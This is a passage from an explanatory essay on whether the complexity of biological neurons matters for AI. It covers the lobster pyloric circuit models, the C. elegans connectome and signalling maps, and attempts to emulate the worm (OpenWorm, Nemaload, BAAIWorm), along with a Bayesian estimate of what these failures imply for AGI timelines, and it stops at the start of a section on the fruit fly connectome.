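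The same research group has since applied the method to human neurons, again using computer models. Shapira and colleagues report that networks of every depth tested imitated a model human neuron less accurately than a model rat neuron. They attribute this to the human neuron's larger and more branched dendrites and to NMDA receptors that respond more steeply to voltage.

### Different circuits with the same rhythm

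A detailed model needs a value for every conductance and synapse, and a small circuit in crabs and lobsters shows how much these values can vary. The stomatogastric ganglion is a cluster of neurons that controls their stomach muscles. Some of its neurons produce the pyloric rhythm, in which three types of neuron fire bursts of spikes in a fixed order.

In 2004, Eve Marder's laboratory at Brandeis University simulated this circuit with three model neurons and seven synapses. The researchers gave each synapse one of five or six strengths, used five or six versions of each neuron, and ran all 20,250,000 combinations. About 20% fired in the right order. The researchers compared the simulated circuits with recordings from 99 lobsters on 15 features, such as the length of each burst, and 452,516 circuits (2.2% of the total) fell within the normal range on all 15. Some of those circuits had almost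 identical rhythms even though their synapses and channels differed at least threefold in strength. For all but one of the synapses, every strength tested, including zero, appeared in at least one circuit that worked.

Marder (2018) reported, in the abstract of a conference talk, that many important properties of the circuit also differ between real animals, by a factor of two to six. *When can neuronal activity-dependent homeostatic plasticity maintain circuit-level properties?* describes a set of simpler model circuits that all fired in the same order and with similar timing, even though seven of their 15 parameters each spanned more than 94% of the allowed range.

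This makes it hard to work out a circuit's properties from its activity. Someone who knows only that the product of two numbers is 12 cannot tell whether they are 3 and 4 or 2 and 6, and measuring the product more precisely won't help. Similarly, Kording and colleagues say that many sets of parameters can explain the same neuroscience recordings, and that more data alone does not settle which is right. Disturbing the circuit helps, because circuits that normally behave alike may respond differently. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* gives the example of injecting current into one neuron and measuring how the rhythm shifts.

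A wiring diagram would not settle the matter either, because it does not show the neurons' own ion channels. Fournier, Alonso and Marder (2025), in *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic conductances*, built 100 different models of the pyloric circuit and randomly changed either the synapses or these channels. In all 100, changes to the channels disrupted the rhythm more easily than changes of the same percentage to the synapses. But the synapses in this circuit are all inhibitory, and Fournier and colleagues caution that the cortex may be different.

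A biologist who wants to copy a particular lobster's circuit has to find that lobster's values, but an engineer who only wants the rhythm can use any of the 452,516 sets of values that worked. The details still matter, since nearly 98% of the combinations failed. The values have to suit one another, and finding a combination that works is a search problem, as is training an artificial network. It is unknown whether thinking tolerates as much variation as a stomach rhythm does.

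### Whether intelligence needs the complications

The evidence that neurons are complicated is strong. Whether intelligence needs those complications is a separate question, and none of these experiments tested it.

Some of a neuron's complexity may have little to do with thinking and instead meet needs that a chip in a data centre doesn't have. A neuron has to grow, repair itself and keep working for years while its proteins wear out and are replaced. A crab's neurons also have to keep its stomach rhythm going as the temperature of the sea changes.

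Other complications clearly affect what a neuron computes, and NMDA receptors are the best example. But Beniaguev and colleagues used about 1,000 simple units to imitate a neuron with these receptors, so enough simple units can reproduce this kind of complexity. Their network also ran several orders of magnitude faster than the detailed simulation it copied. They suggest that learning in such a neuron would change only the weights at its synapses, while the rest of the imitating network stayed fixed. If so, most of the units would do the same job for every neuron of that type and would not store anything the animal had learned.

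Idan Segev, one of the three, thinks AI would benefit from more realistic neurons and has called for engineers to replace each simple unit with a small deep network. Anthony Zador, another neuroscientist, told Quanta Magazine that it was an open question whether this would bring any computational advantage. A good test would be to train a network of realistic neurons and a network of simple units with the same computing power and data, and see which learned more. Comparing species cannot settle the question, because human neurons seem to be more complex than rat neurons but people also have far more of them, about 16 billion in the cortex alone.

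Modern language models are evidence that artificial general intelligence doesn't strictly require realistic neurons. They have no dendrites or ion channels and consist largely of weighted sums and other simple operations, yet they already do a good deal of human cognitive work. Even if realistic neurons aren't necessary, they might let a machine learn from less data or use less energy.

The complexity of neurons therefore supports the computation reading of the worm argument more than it supports the necessity reading. How much extra computing power a machine would need to match a brain depends on whether it has to reproduce the timing of every spike or only what the rest of the brain uses.

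## What the nematode's wiring diagram records and omits

A neuron's effect on an animal also depends on which cells it connects to. The 1986 *C. elegans* connectome lists nearly all of these connections.

### Tracing 302 neurons by hand

Synapses are too small to make out with a light microscope, so Sydney Brenner's group used an electron microscope, which can only image very thin slices. *The beginning of connectomics* (Emmons, 2015) describes the project, which took 15 years. Nichol Thomson, a technician, cut worms into long unbroken series of slices and photographed them. John White tried to trace the neurons through the images with a room-sized computer, but it had only 64 kilobytes of memory and never worked well enough. He and Eileen Southgate instead traced them by hand on large prints. They gave each neuron a coloured number and marked it in each successive print, recording the synapses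 as they went. When two tracks merged at a branch point, they belonged to the same cell, so one set of numbers had to be removed.

None of the series covered the whole nervous system. Where two series overlapped, the cells and connections were similar enough for the group to match them and join the pieces. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the pieces came from three adult hermaphrodites (the self-fertilising sex, which has 302 neurons), one larva and one adult male. The combined diagram may therefore not match any individual worm exactly.

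The map explained some behaviour. A worm moves backwards when touched lightly on the head and forwards when touched lightly on the tail. In the map, likely touch-sensing cells in the head connect to the circuit for moving backwards, and those in the tail connect to the circuit for moving forwards. Martin Chalfie and John Sulston killed these cells with a laser, and the worms stopped responding to a gentle stroke with an eyebrow hair. Other behaviours have been harder to trace. In 2024, Emmons wrote in *Comprehensive analysis of the C. elegans connectome reveals novel circuits and functions* that the functions of many of the worm's neurons were still unknown.

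### Later maps, and why their counts differ

Biologists have revised the map several times. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2009) filled a large gap in its coverage of the nerve cord that runs along the worm's belly. In 2019, Steven Cook and colleagues published maps of both sexes, and OpenWorm's *Cook et al. 2019* lists the errors they corrected. The 1986 map had mixed up the fibres of two neurons in the nerve cord, for example, and had no data for some of the smaller cords. It also misclassified three types of motor neuron, which connect to muscles, as interneurons, which connect neurons to one another.

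Another group mapped the main part of the brain in eight genetically identical hermaphrodites of different ages, according to *Modeling the Evolution of Biological Neural Networks Based on Caenorhabditis elegans Connectomes*. *Edge-colored directed subgraph enumeration on the connectome* reports 775 connections in the newly hatched worm and about 2,190 in each of the two adults.

Published totals for the adult vary a lot, even though everyone agrees on the 302 neurons. Two papers from 2026, *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* and *Signed motif analysis of the Caenorhabditis elegans neuronal network* (Szilagyi, Gulyas and colleagues, 2026), give very different numbers of chemical synapses:

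| Source | Neurons covered | Chemical connections | Chemical synapses | Gap junctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emmons, on the 1986 map | 302 | not given | about 5,000 | about 600 |
| *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* | 279 | 2,194 | 6,393 | 890 |
| Szilagyi and colleagues | 297 | 3,638 | 20,589 | not given |

Part of the confusion comes from mixing up connections and synapses. A connection runs from one neuron to another and can consist of many synapses, with an average of about three in the second row. The sources also cover different cells. The second row includes 279 neurons, excluding 20 in the pharynx, the muscular tube the worm feeds with, and three that have no synapses with other neurons.

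The rules for counting differ too. WormWiring's *Updates and News* describes a reanalysis of the original 1986 images that weights each connection by the size of its synapses as well as their number. In a total of these weights, one large synapse can add as much as several small ones, which may partly explain the high figure in the last row.

### What the map leaves out

A connectome does not show a connection's sign, meaning whether it excites or inhibits the receiving neuron. Modellers commonly assume that the 26 worm neurons that release the chemical GABA are inhibitory, and they predict other signs from the genes active in each neuron. These predictions can be wrong. The temperature-sensing neuron AFD has the machinery to inhibit its partner AIY with one chemical, but it excites AIY overall because it also releases a neuropeptide.

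The wiring diagram also omits the strength of each connection. A synapse has little effect if the receiving cell has few of the right receptors, and electron microscope images do not show receptors or ion channels. Modellers often assume that strength is proportional to the number of synapses, but this ignores differences in receptors.

Most worm neurons are thought to signal with graded changes in voltage, unlike typical cortical neurons, which fire all-or-nothing spikes. A small rise in voltage releases a little of the signalling chemical, and a larger rise releases more. *Causal-fate dynamics of unrealized influence* (2026) uses a model of this kind. Building such a model requires knowing how much chemical each neuron releases at each voltage, which the wiring diagram doesn't record.

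Finally, the slices come from dead worms, so they show the wiring at one moment and miss the changes that learning and neuromodulators cause.

### Counting the unknowns in a simple model

It is possible to count how much is missing. Suppose a modeller gives each neuron the leaky equation from the previous section but replaces the spikes with graded signals:

τᵢ dVᵢ/dt = −(Vᵢ − Eᵢ) + Σ wᵢⱼ s(Vⱼ) + Σ gᵢⱼ(Vⱼ − Vᵢ)

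V, E and τ are defined as before, and i and j label the neurons. The first sum covers the chemical connections, each with a weight w that is positive if the connection excites and negative if it inhibits. The S-shaped function s describes how much neurotransmitter a neuron releases at each voltage, with a different midpoint and steepness for each neuron. The second sum covers the gap junctions, where the current is proportional to the voltage difference between the neurons.

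Each neuron then has four unknown values: τ, E, and the midpoint and steepness of its curve. Using the connection counts from *Synchronization properties in C. elegans*, in which the 890 gap junctions join 514 pairs of neurons, the total is:

- 4 × 302 = 1,208 values for the neurons
- 2,194 weights for the chemical connections
- 514 strengths for the gap junctions

The model has 3,916 unknowns, or 5,360 if it uses Szilagyi and colleagues' count of 3,638 chemical connections. It has only one voltage per neuron and leaves out neuromodulators and learning.

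The map is still a great help. Without it, the modeller would have to consider 302 × 301 = 90,902 possible chemical connections and half as many possible gap junctions. The map rules out about 98% of them.

3,916 is a tiny number compared with the billions of weights in a large language model. But a worm modeller, like a biologist copying a particular lobster's circuit, needs the animal's own values, and nobody has measured most of the worm's.

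### Stimulating one neuron at a time

In *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023) measured how neurons affect one another in living worms. They engineered worms in which every neuron had a protein that activates the neuron under purple light, a second protein that glows more brightly when the neuron's calcium level rises (a sign of activity), and coloured markers that help to identify the neuron. Activating neurons with light is called optogenetics.

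The team held each worm still but awake under a microscope. Every 30 seconds they aimed a laser at one neuron for a third or half of a second and recorded the calcium activity of the neurons in the worm's head. They did this in 113 worms for up to 40 minutes each. The combined measurements covered 23,433 ordered pairs of neurons, or 66% of the possible pairs in the head. They tested some pairs once and others as many as 59 times.

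The team called 1,310 of the pairs, or 6%, functionally connected because the second neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test. The other 94% are not all unconnected, because many passed neither this test nor a separate test for the *absence* of a response. About 11% of the functional connections were inhibitory. That is probably an underestimate, since researchers can see inhibition only in a neuron that is already active.

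Some results fitted the wiring diagram well. Activating AVER, a neuron involved in moving backwards, activated AVAR, which it connects to through many synapses. In general, a neuron was more likely to respond if it was directly connected to the stimulated one. But for a large share of directly connected pairs, the test indicated that stimulating one neuron produced no response in the other.

A signal can reach a neuron through several others, so it would be unfair to compare these measurements with synapse counts alone. Randi and colleagues therefore simulated the whole network. They based the strength of each connection on its number of synapses and its sign on gene expression, and made common assumptions about timing. Neurons that the simulation predicted would respond strongly tended to have larger measured responses, but the overall fit was poor. The usual score for fit, R², is 1 for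 perfect predictions and 0 for a model that does no better than always predicting the average response. The simulation scored below 0. Choosing the strengths and signs that best matched the measurements improved the fit, but it remained poor.

One possible reason was that some signals travel outside the wiring. Neurons can release neuropeptides and other neuromodulators from packets called dense-core vesicles, and these chemicals drift to cells with the right receptors. To test this, the team repeated the experiment in 18 worms with a mutation in *unc-31*, a gene that neurons need to release the contents of these packets. The mutants had a smaller proportion of functional connections, and their responses matched the wiring diagram better than those of normal worms, though still poorly.

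The clearest example is a neuron called RID, which has few outgoing synapses. The simulation predicted that activating it would have almost no effect on three types of neuron: URX, ADL and AWB. All three responded strongly in normal worms, but weakly or not at all in the mutants. All three have receptors for neuropeptides that RID produces.

The team then searched for other pairs that were functionally connected in normal worms but passed the test for no response in the mutants. They found 53, most with a matching peptide and receptor. These signals were about as fast as the others, some taking less than a second, although biologists had mostly studied neuropeptides as slow regulators.

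The mutant test therefore explains part of the disagreement, and the simulation's assumptions may explain much of the rest. According to The Transmitter's *Worms help untangle brain structure/function mystery*, Matthew Creamer and others in the same laboratory later built a model that could use only the worm's real connections and trained it on part of the 2023 data. The model predicted the remaining responses, including some between neurons with no direct connection, and did much worse when the wiring was scrambled. So the wiring matters a great deal, but researchers need recordings of neural activity to find out what it does.

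The experiment had other limitations. Its worms were much less active than normal ones, with an average speed of about 0.02 millimetres per second instead of 0.15. The team stimulated only one neuron at a time, so they could not see how signals from several neurons combine. The same pair of neurons could also respond differently from one trial to the next, sometimes even with the opposite sign.

Even so, in separate recordings of unstimulated worms, the measured signals predicted which neurons would be active together better than the wiring diagram did. This supports Asterisk's explanation that worm models have stalled largely for lack of data, and so counts somewhat against the evidence reading.

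### Two networks with different shapes

Even if individual connections do not match, the wiring and the signals might have the same broad organisation. Dvali, Seguin and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging network architecture of the C. elegans connectome and signaling network*, checked this for the 188 neurons in the head. The anatomical network had 3,250 connections and the signalling network had 1,151. (The anatomical total is high for so few neurons because it includes gap junctions and any connection that appears even once in any of four maps.)

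An algorithm sorted the neurons in each network into groups with similar patterns of connection. It found 20 groups in the wiring and six in the signals. Only the pharynx, which has two synaptic connections to the rest of the nervous system, formed a clear group in both. The two sets of groups scored 0.105 for similarity, where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means no more overlap than chance.

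The two networks also have different hubs, the best-connected neurons, which connect densely to one another. Only AVEL and AVER, a left and right pair that help the worm move backwards, were hubs in both. In the wiring, connections tend to run from sensory neurons to interneurons to motor neurons, but the signals had no clear direction of this kind.

The two networks would differ even if all signals travelled along the wiring, because the wiring diagram shows only direct links, while the signalling network also includes a neuron's effects through other cells. The signalling network may also be biased, since neurons that the researchers measured more often tended to have more connections in it. Dvali and colleagues argue that this cannot fully explain the hubs, and they found similar differences when they adjusted the two networks to have the same density of connections. Their results make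 it risky to infer a neuron's importance from its number of synapses.

### Maps of the chemical signals

Biologists have also tried to map the signals that travel outside synapses. *The Multilayer Connectome of Caenorhabditis elegans* (Bentley, Branicky and colleagues, 2016) does this for the monoamines, a group of neuromodulators that includes dopamine and serotonin. The map connects every neuron that releases a monoamine to every neuron with a receptor for it. Only 18 neurons release a monoamine, but the map gives them 1,940 connections, 96% of which link neurons that have no synapse or gap junction between them.

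Neuropeptides are harder because there are so many of them. The worm makes more than 300. To map their signals, Ripoll-Sánchez, Watteyne and colleagues (2023), in *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans*, combined three kinds of data:

1. Laboratory tests of more than 55,000 combinations of peptide and receptor had shown which peptides activate which receptors. The team kept the combinations that work at low concentrations, which left 92 pairs of peptide and receptor genes.
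2. Measurements of gene activity showed which neurons make each peptide and each receptor.
3. Electron microscope images showed where each neuron's fibres run.

Researchers mapping the worm's peptide signalling counted one neuron as connected to another if the first makes a peptide, the second makes a matching receptor, and the two are close enough for the peptide to reach the second. To decide how close that is, they looked for receptors that would be useless if peptides could not travel far. For example, only one type of neuron makes the peptide CAPA-1, and its fibres lie in one of the four layers of the worm's main nerve bundle. But neurons in all four layers have the receptor for CAPA-1, so the peptide presumably spreads between layers.

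In the version that limits peptides to a single bundle of fibres, 34% of all possible peptide connections exist. The share rises to 44% if peptides can spread throughout the head, the midbody or the tail. For synapses, the share is 2.5%. The two CAN neurons have no chemical synapses but many peptide connections.

These connections are only possible ones, because the researchers did not observe any peptide being released, and a neuron may make a receptor without responding noticeably to it. They also set strict thresholds, and about two-thirds of the worm's roughly 150 known or suspected peptide receptors have no partner in the map. The map could therefore overstate some kinds of signalling and miss others entirely.

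Humans and the nematode have similar numbers of genes for peptide receptors, so at least this part of the chemistry does not become more varied in proportion to the number of neurons.

### Combining the layers

The most recent work, *Thermodynamic connectivity reveals functional specialization and multiplex organization of extrasynaptic signaling* (Sunil, Benali and Moutuou, 2026), combines the maps of synapses and gap junctions with 54,035 possible peptide connections. It first estimates how easily a signal could get from each neuron to every other through the wiring by adding up all the routes between them. A route of n synapses has a weight of e^(−βn). With the chosen β of 5.103, each extra synapse reduces a route's weight by a factor of about 165, so a direct connection counts for much more than any single indirect route.

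The researchers then repeated the calculation on networks with the same number of connections per neuron but otherwise random wiring. About 10% of the peptide connections ran alongside routes that were unusually strong in the real worm, and many of these involved motor neurons for crawling. Another 78% ran alongside routes that were no stronger than in the random networks. The remaining 12% linked neurons with no such route between them. The two CAN neurons and one called M4 were among the best connected in this last group. These three neurons have few synapses, but they are the only ones the worm cannot live without.

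Sunil and colleagues interpret these groups as having separate jobs, such as supporting movement or keeping the worm alive. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the neurons' known roles and did not record any activity.

Adding peptides to the simple model would raise the number of unknowns from 3,916 to nearly 58,000 if each of the 54,035 peptide connections had its own strength. If a given peptide and receptor had the same effect wherever they occurred, the modeller would need only 92 more values. Nobody knows how accurate that shortcut would be.

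The layers also come from different animals. The wiring comes largely from worms that Brenner's group sliced decades ago, while the signalling data are averages over 113 engineered worms. Zanichelli and colleagues note that structural and functional data from the same individual are exceptionally rare for any species. When two genetically identical worms respond differently to the same stimulus, researchers therefore cannot tell from these maps whether the cause is their wiring, their chemistry or what happened to them earlier.

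## Attempts to simulate the nematode and why they have fallen short

Researchers started building computer models of the worm long before anyone had measured how its neurons affect one another. They filled the gaps with guesses, data from other animals, or whatever values made the simulated worm behave correctly.

Ernst Niebur and Paul Erdös published an early simulation of the nematode in 1991, a physical model of how the worm moves. According to Asterisk, teams at the University of Oregon and in Japan announced plans in the late 1990s for more ambitious models that would use the worm's wiring diagram, but neither project got properly under way. In 2004, researchers at Hiroshima University described a simulation of the circuits that control movement. Their virtual worm responded to a poke on the head and did little else.

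The Hiroshima team knew which neurons connect to which, but not the neurons' electrical properties. They used machine learning to find values for these properties that made the simulated worm respond to a poke as a real worm does. This was weak evidence that the values were right, because many sets of values can produce the same behaviour, as simulations of the lobster's stomach circuit showed. With the values they found, the simulated worm might respond wrongly to other stimuli.

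### OpenWorm

On 1 January 2010, the engineer Giovanni Idili tweeted a New Year's resolution to simulate the worm's whole brain. Stephen Larson, a neuroscience student in San Diego, saw the tweet, and by early 2011 the two had gathered a team for OpenWorm, an open-source project to simulate the entire animal. *OpenWorm* (Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues, 2014) describes the project's two main parts, simulations of the worm's neurons and of its soft body moving through fluid. The team had electrical recordings for only a few of the worm's ion channels, so they inferred the properties of others from similar channels in other species.

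In 2015, Larson told CNN that the project was 20 to 30 percent of the way to where it needed to be. The current model, described in OpenWorm's *Modeling Phase Roadmap* (2026), has 302 neurons, 95 muscles and a body of about 100,000 particles, which bends in waves like a crawling worm. The neurons differ only in their connections, and all have the same four generic ion channels, which the modellers borrowed from muscle. Signals pass from the neurons to the body but not back, so the simulated worm cannot sense anything.

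OpenWorm reports that the model's speed, curvature and wave frequency come within 15% of those of real worms. But this comparison would need runs much longer than the standard 15 milliseconds, because a crawling worm takes about two seconds to complete one wave. The project's software for checking movement automatically was also broken when OpenWorm wrote the roadmap in February. OpenWorm planned to give the model 128 distinct types of neuron by September 2026 and a sense of touch by December.

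### Nemaload and the forecast for 2020

David Dalrymple, then at MIT, thought the wiring diagram was the wrong place to start. He compared a connectome to a circuit diagram with everything but the wires erased. His project, Nemaload, would use light to stimulate individual neurons in living worms thousands of times and record how the rest of the network responded. A statistical program would choose each stimulation based on earlier results.

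In 2011, Dalrymple wrote on the forum LessWrong that he expected to finish in two or three years, and that he would be "Extremely Surprised" if the problem were still open in 2020. *Whole Brain Emulation*, a 2021 LessWrong post, records that when another user asked for probabilities, he gave 76% for a complete functional simulation by June 2014 and 99.8% for one by the start of 2020. A well-calibrated forecaster is wrong on about one in 500 predictions made with 99.8% confidence. Dalrymple left the project in 2012, and nobody else had solved the problem by 2020. He had correctly identified the missing data but badly underestimated how long it would take to collect them.

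### BAAIWorm

BAAIWorm, which a Beijing team led by Lei Ma published in December 2024, is probably the most detailed model so far. It is *closed-loop*, meaning that what the worm senses affects its movement, and its movement changes what it senses next. The National Biomedical Imaging Center's *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans* describes the network as covering all 302 neurons, but Zanichelli and colleagues put the number at 136.

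The team divided each neuron into compartments less than two micrometres long and gave the neurons 14 types of ion channel. They checked their models of five neurons against electrical recordings from real ones, and used those models to set the parameters for other neurons with similar functions.

An optimisation algorithm then adjusted the strengths of the connections until the simulated neurons were active together in roughly the same patterns as neurons in calcium recordings. The team measured this with correlations, which run from −1 (one neuron's activity always falls as the other's rises) to 1 (they rise and fall together). The mean squared error was 0.076, so a typical correlation was off by about 0.28. Since the team had tuned the model to match recordings of this kind, this error measures how well the model fits, not how well it predicts. The team also did not constrain the algorithm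 to match what biologists know about each neuron's neurotransmitters, so a connection that excites in the model might inhibit in the worm.

The network controls a body with 96 muscles in a three-dimensional fluid. The concentration of food around the simulated worm affects its sensory neurons, and it zigzags towards the food as real worms do. When the team removed the neurons' branches or the connections between neurons, the worm moved forward less well. This is a weak test, because almost any network would work worse without its connections. Silencing one particular neuron in both the model and living worms, and comparing the effects, would be more informative.

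The model does not learn, and the only behaviour it reproduces is zigzagging towards food. It also leaves out neuropeptides, as do all the other worm simulations that Zanichelli and colleagues reviewed.

Even the zigzagging may not be reproducible. In the summer of 2025, an independent team spent six weeks trying to reproduce it, as they describe in *Frontier Approaches to Whole Brain Emulation (WBE)*. The simulation ran, but the worm's distance from the food consistently differed from what they expected. They looked for a fault in the calculation of the food gradient and discussed the results with one of the original researchers. They spent only four days on this test, just after trying to move the program to a different type of computer, so the problem may have been in their set-up. Their result is a reason to repeat the test, but it does not show that the original claim was false.

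### Other recent models

The basic model in *Modular integration of neural connectomics, dynamics and biomechanics* (Kim, Florman and colleagues, 2025) covers 279 neurons. Kim and colleagues did not fit any neuron or synapse individually. The strength of a connection depends on its number of synapses and a constant for each type of connection, and its sign depends on the neurotransmitter. When the researchers applied current to neurons involved in movement, the simulated worm crawled forwards or backwards, and a second stimulus during crawling could make it turn or avoid something. Removing neurons from the model also reproduced some results of earlier touch experiments on living worms.

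This is encouraging, since nobody had tuned the model to produce these behaviours, but the agreement is mostly qualitative. In a more precise test, the team pushed the simulated body with a wave-like force, calculated the neural activity that would result, and let that activity move the body. The postures differed from those of real worms by about 4%, compared with about 20% when the force acted on the body alone. The simulated nervous system made the movement more realistic, but the force had already supplied the rhythm.

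Instead of modelling ion channels and synapses, Quilee Simeon and colleagues trained artificial neural networks on the first half of each of their recordings from 284 worms and tested them on the second half. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, these networks could predict neural activity about 20 seconds ahead. To predict about two minutes ahead, they would need recordings from roughly 8,400 worms. The networks do not simulate the worm's body or predict its behaviour.

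*Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (Cohen and Dunkel, 2026) linked the activity of 12 neurons to forward movement, backward movement and turns to either side. It also calculated which patterns of activity would steer a worm along a complicated path. The obvious next step is to try these patterns in living worms using optogenetics, which would be a much better test than another comparison with existing recordings.

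### What a validated emulation would have to predict

Some models of the worm include nearly all of its neurons, and at least one connects detailed neurons to a body and an environment in a closed loop. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) describes BAAIWorm fairly as a model of one type of behaviour, not a complete digital twin. Nobody has a validated emulation. It would have to predict correctly what living worms do in situations the modellers had not used to build it, and do so through the same internal mechanisms as the worm.

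In *The time is ripe to reverse engineer an entire nervous system*, Haspel, Baker and colleagues (2023) propose a demanding standard. A group of 1,000 simulated worms that vary as real worms do should respond to any stimulation in the same way as 1,000 real worms. A single model should be able to crawl, turn, stop, feed, defecate and lay eggs, and should choose between these activities as a worm would. It should also predict the activity of every neuron.

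The Transmitter's *Whole-brain, bottom-up neuroscience* suggests a test for the internal causes. Researchers would remove an ion channel from the model, use gene editing to remove the same channel from living worms, and see whether the model and the worms change in the same way.

Haspel and colleagues leave learning out of their minimum standard because it takes longer than the recordings they have in mind. In 2014, the programmer Jeff Kaufman had proposed a test for learning. Researchers would train one group of worms to respond to a signal in one way and a second group to respond in another, then scan and simulate both groups. If each simulated worm responded as its original had learned to, the scan would have captured something about that individual. Existing models could not pass this test because they describe a generic worm.

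### The proposal to stimulate every neuron

Haspel and colleagues want to find each neuron's *input-output function*, a rule that gives its output for any combination of inputs and any internal state of the worm. They cannot find it from recordings alone, because when two neurons are active together, one may be driving the other, or a third may be driving both. They would have to stimulate neurons, singly and in combination, while recording all the others.

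Haspel and colleagues suggest a mostly automated procedure. A system of tiny channels would place ten paralysed worms side by side under a microscope that images all their neurons about ten times a second. Coloured markers would identify the neurons. Each neuron would have a 1-in-150 chance of making a light-sensitive protein, so a flash of light would activate about two random neurons per worm. One set-up could process about 50,000 worms a year, which they consider clearly sufficient to measure the effects of all 90,000 or so pairwise stimulations.

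At that rate, light would activate each neuron in about 330 worms a year, but each pair of neurons together in only about two. That is plenty for measuring the effects of single neurons but very little for combinations. Researchers would need many set-ups, or a model that can infer what most combinations do from a small sample. They would also need models of the worm's senses, muscles and surroundings to simulate how neural activity produces behaviour.

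Nobody has run the full experiment. The stimulation study by Randi and colleagues used 113 worms, less than 1/400 of the number proposed for each year, and Haspel and colleagues object that such studies have measured only average effects between pairs of neurons. One of the larger sets of recordings from freely moving worms covers about 60 animals, 1,000 minutes and half of the neurons. In 2025, Zanichelli and colleagues found no public budget for the proposal and no research organisation devoted to emulating the worm. The Transmitter's essay also calls for such an effort, because existing datasets are too small to model the whole worm.

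### Missing data, little effort or a barrier of principle

The history fits the view that modellers lacked data. They had enough computing power, since an ordinary modern computer can simulate 302 neurons. Haspel and colleagues write of OpenWorm that "Data was the limiting factor all along", and *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) lists incomplete biological data among the main barriers to large neural simulations in general. If data are the problem, models should improve as they get more, and the neural networks trained on worm recordings did. For the type that scaled best, each doubling of the training data divided the prediction error by about 1.57. This trend may not continue, and predicting neural activity is easier than emulating a worm.

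Simulations of the nematode have also fallen short partly because too little work has gone into them. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and probably no more than 5,000 if related fields are included. Only some of them study worms. OpenWorm relies partly on volunteers and on small stipends for junior researchers. Its 2026 roadmap lists five basic software tasks that should together take about 133 hours, less than a month of full-time work for one person, but the project had not yet named anyone to lead them.

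A 2021 LessWrong exchange shows how much funding and research effort matter when interpreting the lack of a successful worm simulation. In 2011, Kaufman had looked for one, found none, and concluded that emulating a human brain was probably hundreds of years away. The 2021 post began with the same pessimism, but after Dalrymple and others replied, its author added that the field had been understudied and underfunded. Dalrymple had written elsewhere that he would not have had to cancel Nemaload if he had started with $1 million.

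One million dollars would probably not have been enough. According to Asterisk, the tools for observing neurons throughout the worm either did not exist in 2013 or were not ready. Much brighter calcium sensors and faster microscopes arrived over the next few years. Money also does not guarantee success. The Human Brain Project secured about €1 billion from the European Union in 2013 to simulate a human brain and failed to do so, though a human brain is far harder to measure than a worm's. Lack of money and lack of data are not really competing explanations for the failure to simulate the worm, because the experiments that produce the data need funding.

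The third possibility is that the whole approach is mistaken. In *The biggest mystery in neuroscience, according to me*, a researcher who studied worms as a graduate student suspects that nervous systems are not like circuits, and that biologists may not know what the relevant parts are. In HOLO's *Claire L. Evans Is Not Losing Any Sleep over AGI* (2025), Evans concludes that people are "mightily naive" about the possibility of imitating life.

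Repeated failure would be expected whether modellers faced a barrier of this kind or lacked the measurements they needed. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would have to collect the measurements and see whether the models still failed. So far, missing data and limited effort explain the record well enough without a barrier.

### What the failure implies for AGI forecasts

How far the failure supports the evidence reading depends on its cause.

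If simulations of the nematode have fallen short because data are missing, we can infer very little about AGI from the failure, because AI engineers do not have to measure living cells. The failure would matter a great deal to someone who expected AGI to come from copying a brain. It might also matter slightly if AI close to AGI would have helped biologists finish the simulation by now, but AI cannot analyse recordings that nobody has made.

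To the extent that nematode simulations fell short for lack of effort, they are even weaker evidence about AGI, which has no shortage of people or money. Dalrymple's forecast shows that an expert with a promising new tool can be far too confident about dates, which is a warning for AGI forecasters. But his project stopped a year after he made the forecast. AGI forecasts could go wrong in the same way if investment collapsed.

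A barrier of principle could matter more, provided that it also applied to machines that do not copy neurons. Even then, the failures so far are weak evidence for one, as some invented numbers show. Suppose the chance that such a barrier exists is 2% if AGI is near and 10% if it is distant. Suppose also that, without a barrier, missing data and limited effort would still have left the worm without a validated emulation with probability 0.9. Then:

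P(failure | near) = 0.02 + 0.98 × 0.9 = 0.902

P(failure | distant) = 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.9 = 0.910

The failure to simulate the nematode was likely whether or not AGI is near, so it is very weak evidence against near AGI. Someone who began with a 50% probability of near AGI should lower it to 49.8%.

The calculation would change if researchers ran the experiment Haspel and colleagues propose and still could not build a working model. Suppose that, with all those data and no barrier, they would fail with probability 0.2 instead of 0.9. The two probabilities of failure would then be 0.216 and 0.28, and the same person should lower their estimate from 50% to about 44%.

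## What the fruit fly's wiring diagram can predict

The brain of the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* has about 140,000 neurons, more than 450 times as many as the worm's whole nervous system. Even so, models of the fly are ahead of models of the worm in some respects. Nobody has emulated either animal, but a very simple model of the fly's brain has correctly predicted what dozens of types of neuron do. The number of neurons is therefore probably not the main difficulty in simulating a nervous system, although Big Think's argument against mind uploading assumed that simulation gets harder as that number grows.

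### Why a bigger brain can be easier to model

Many fly neurons fire spikes, while most of the worm's are thought to signal with graded voltages. Spikes are easier to predict because a model with somewhat inaccurate connection strengths can still correctly predict whether the next neuron reaches its threshold.

Fly biologists also have excellent genetic tools. They have bred stocks of flies in which they can add a protein to a single type of neuron and then switch that type on with light, silence it, or see when it is active. They already know what many types do, and Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) give several examples in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*. Activating a neuron called DNa02 on one side of the brain turns a walking fly towards that side. Another type makes the fly walk backwards, and a spike in a neuron called the giant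 fibre triggers an escape take-off. Modellers can test their predictions against these known effects, but they can't do the same for many of the worm's neurons because nobody knows what those neurons do.

*A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes* reports that connections with more than ten synapses, or that supply more than 1% of the receiving cell's input, are highly conserved from fly to fly. A model built from one fly should therefore apply roughly to others. The exact strengths of connections vary more, even within one brain. The mushroom body, a region that flies need for learning smells, also varies more, and its most common cell type was almost twice as numerous in one map as in another.

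### The female and male connectomes

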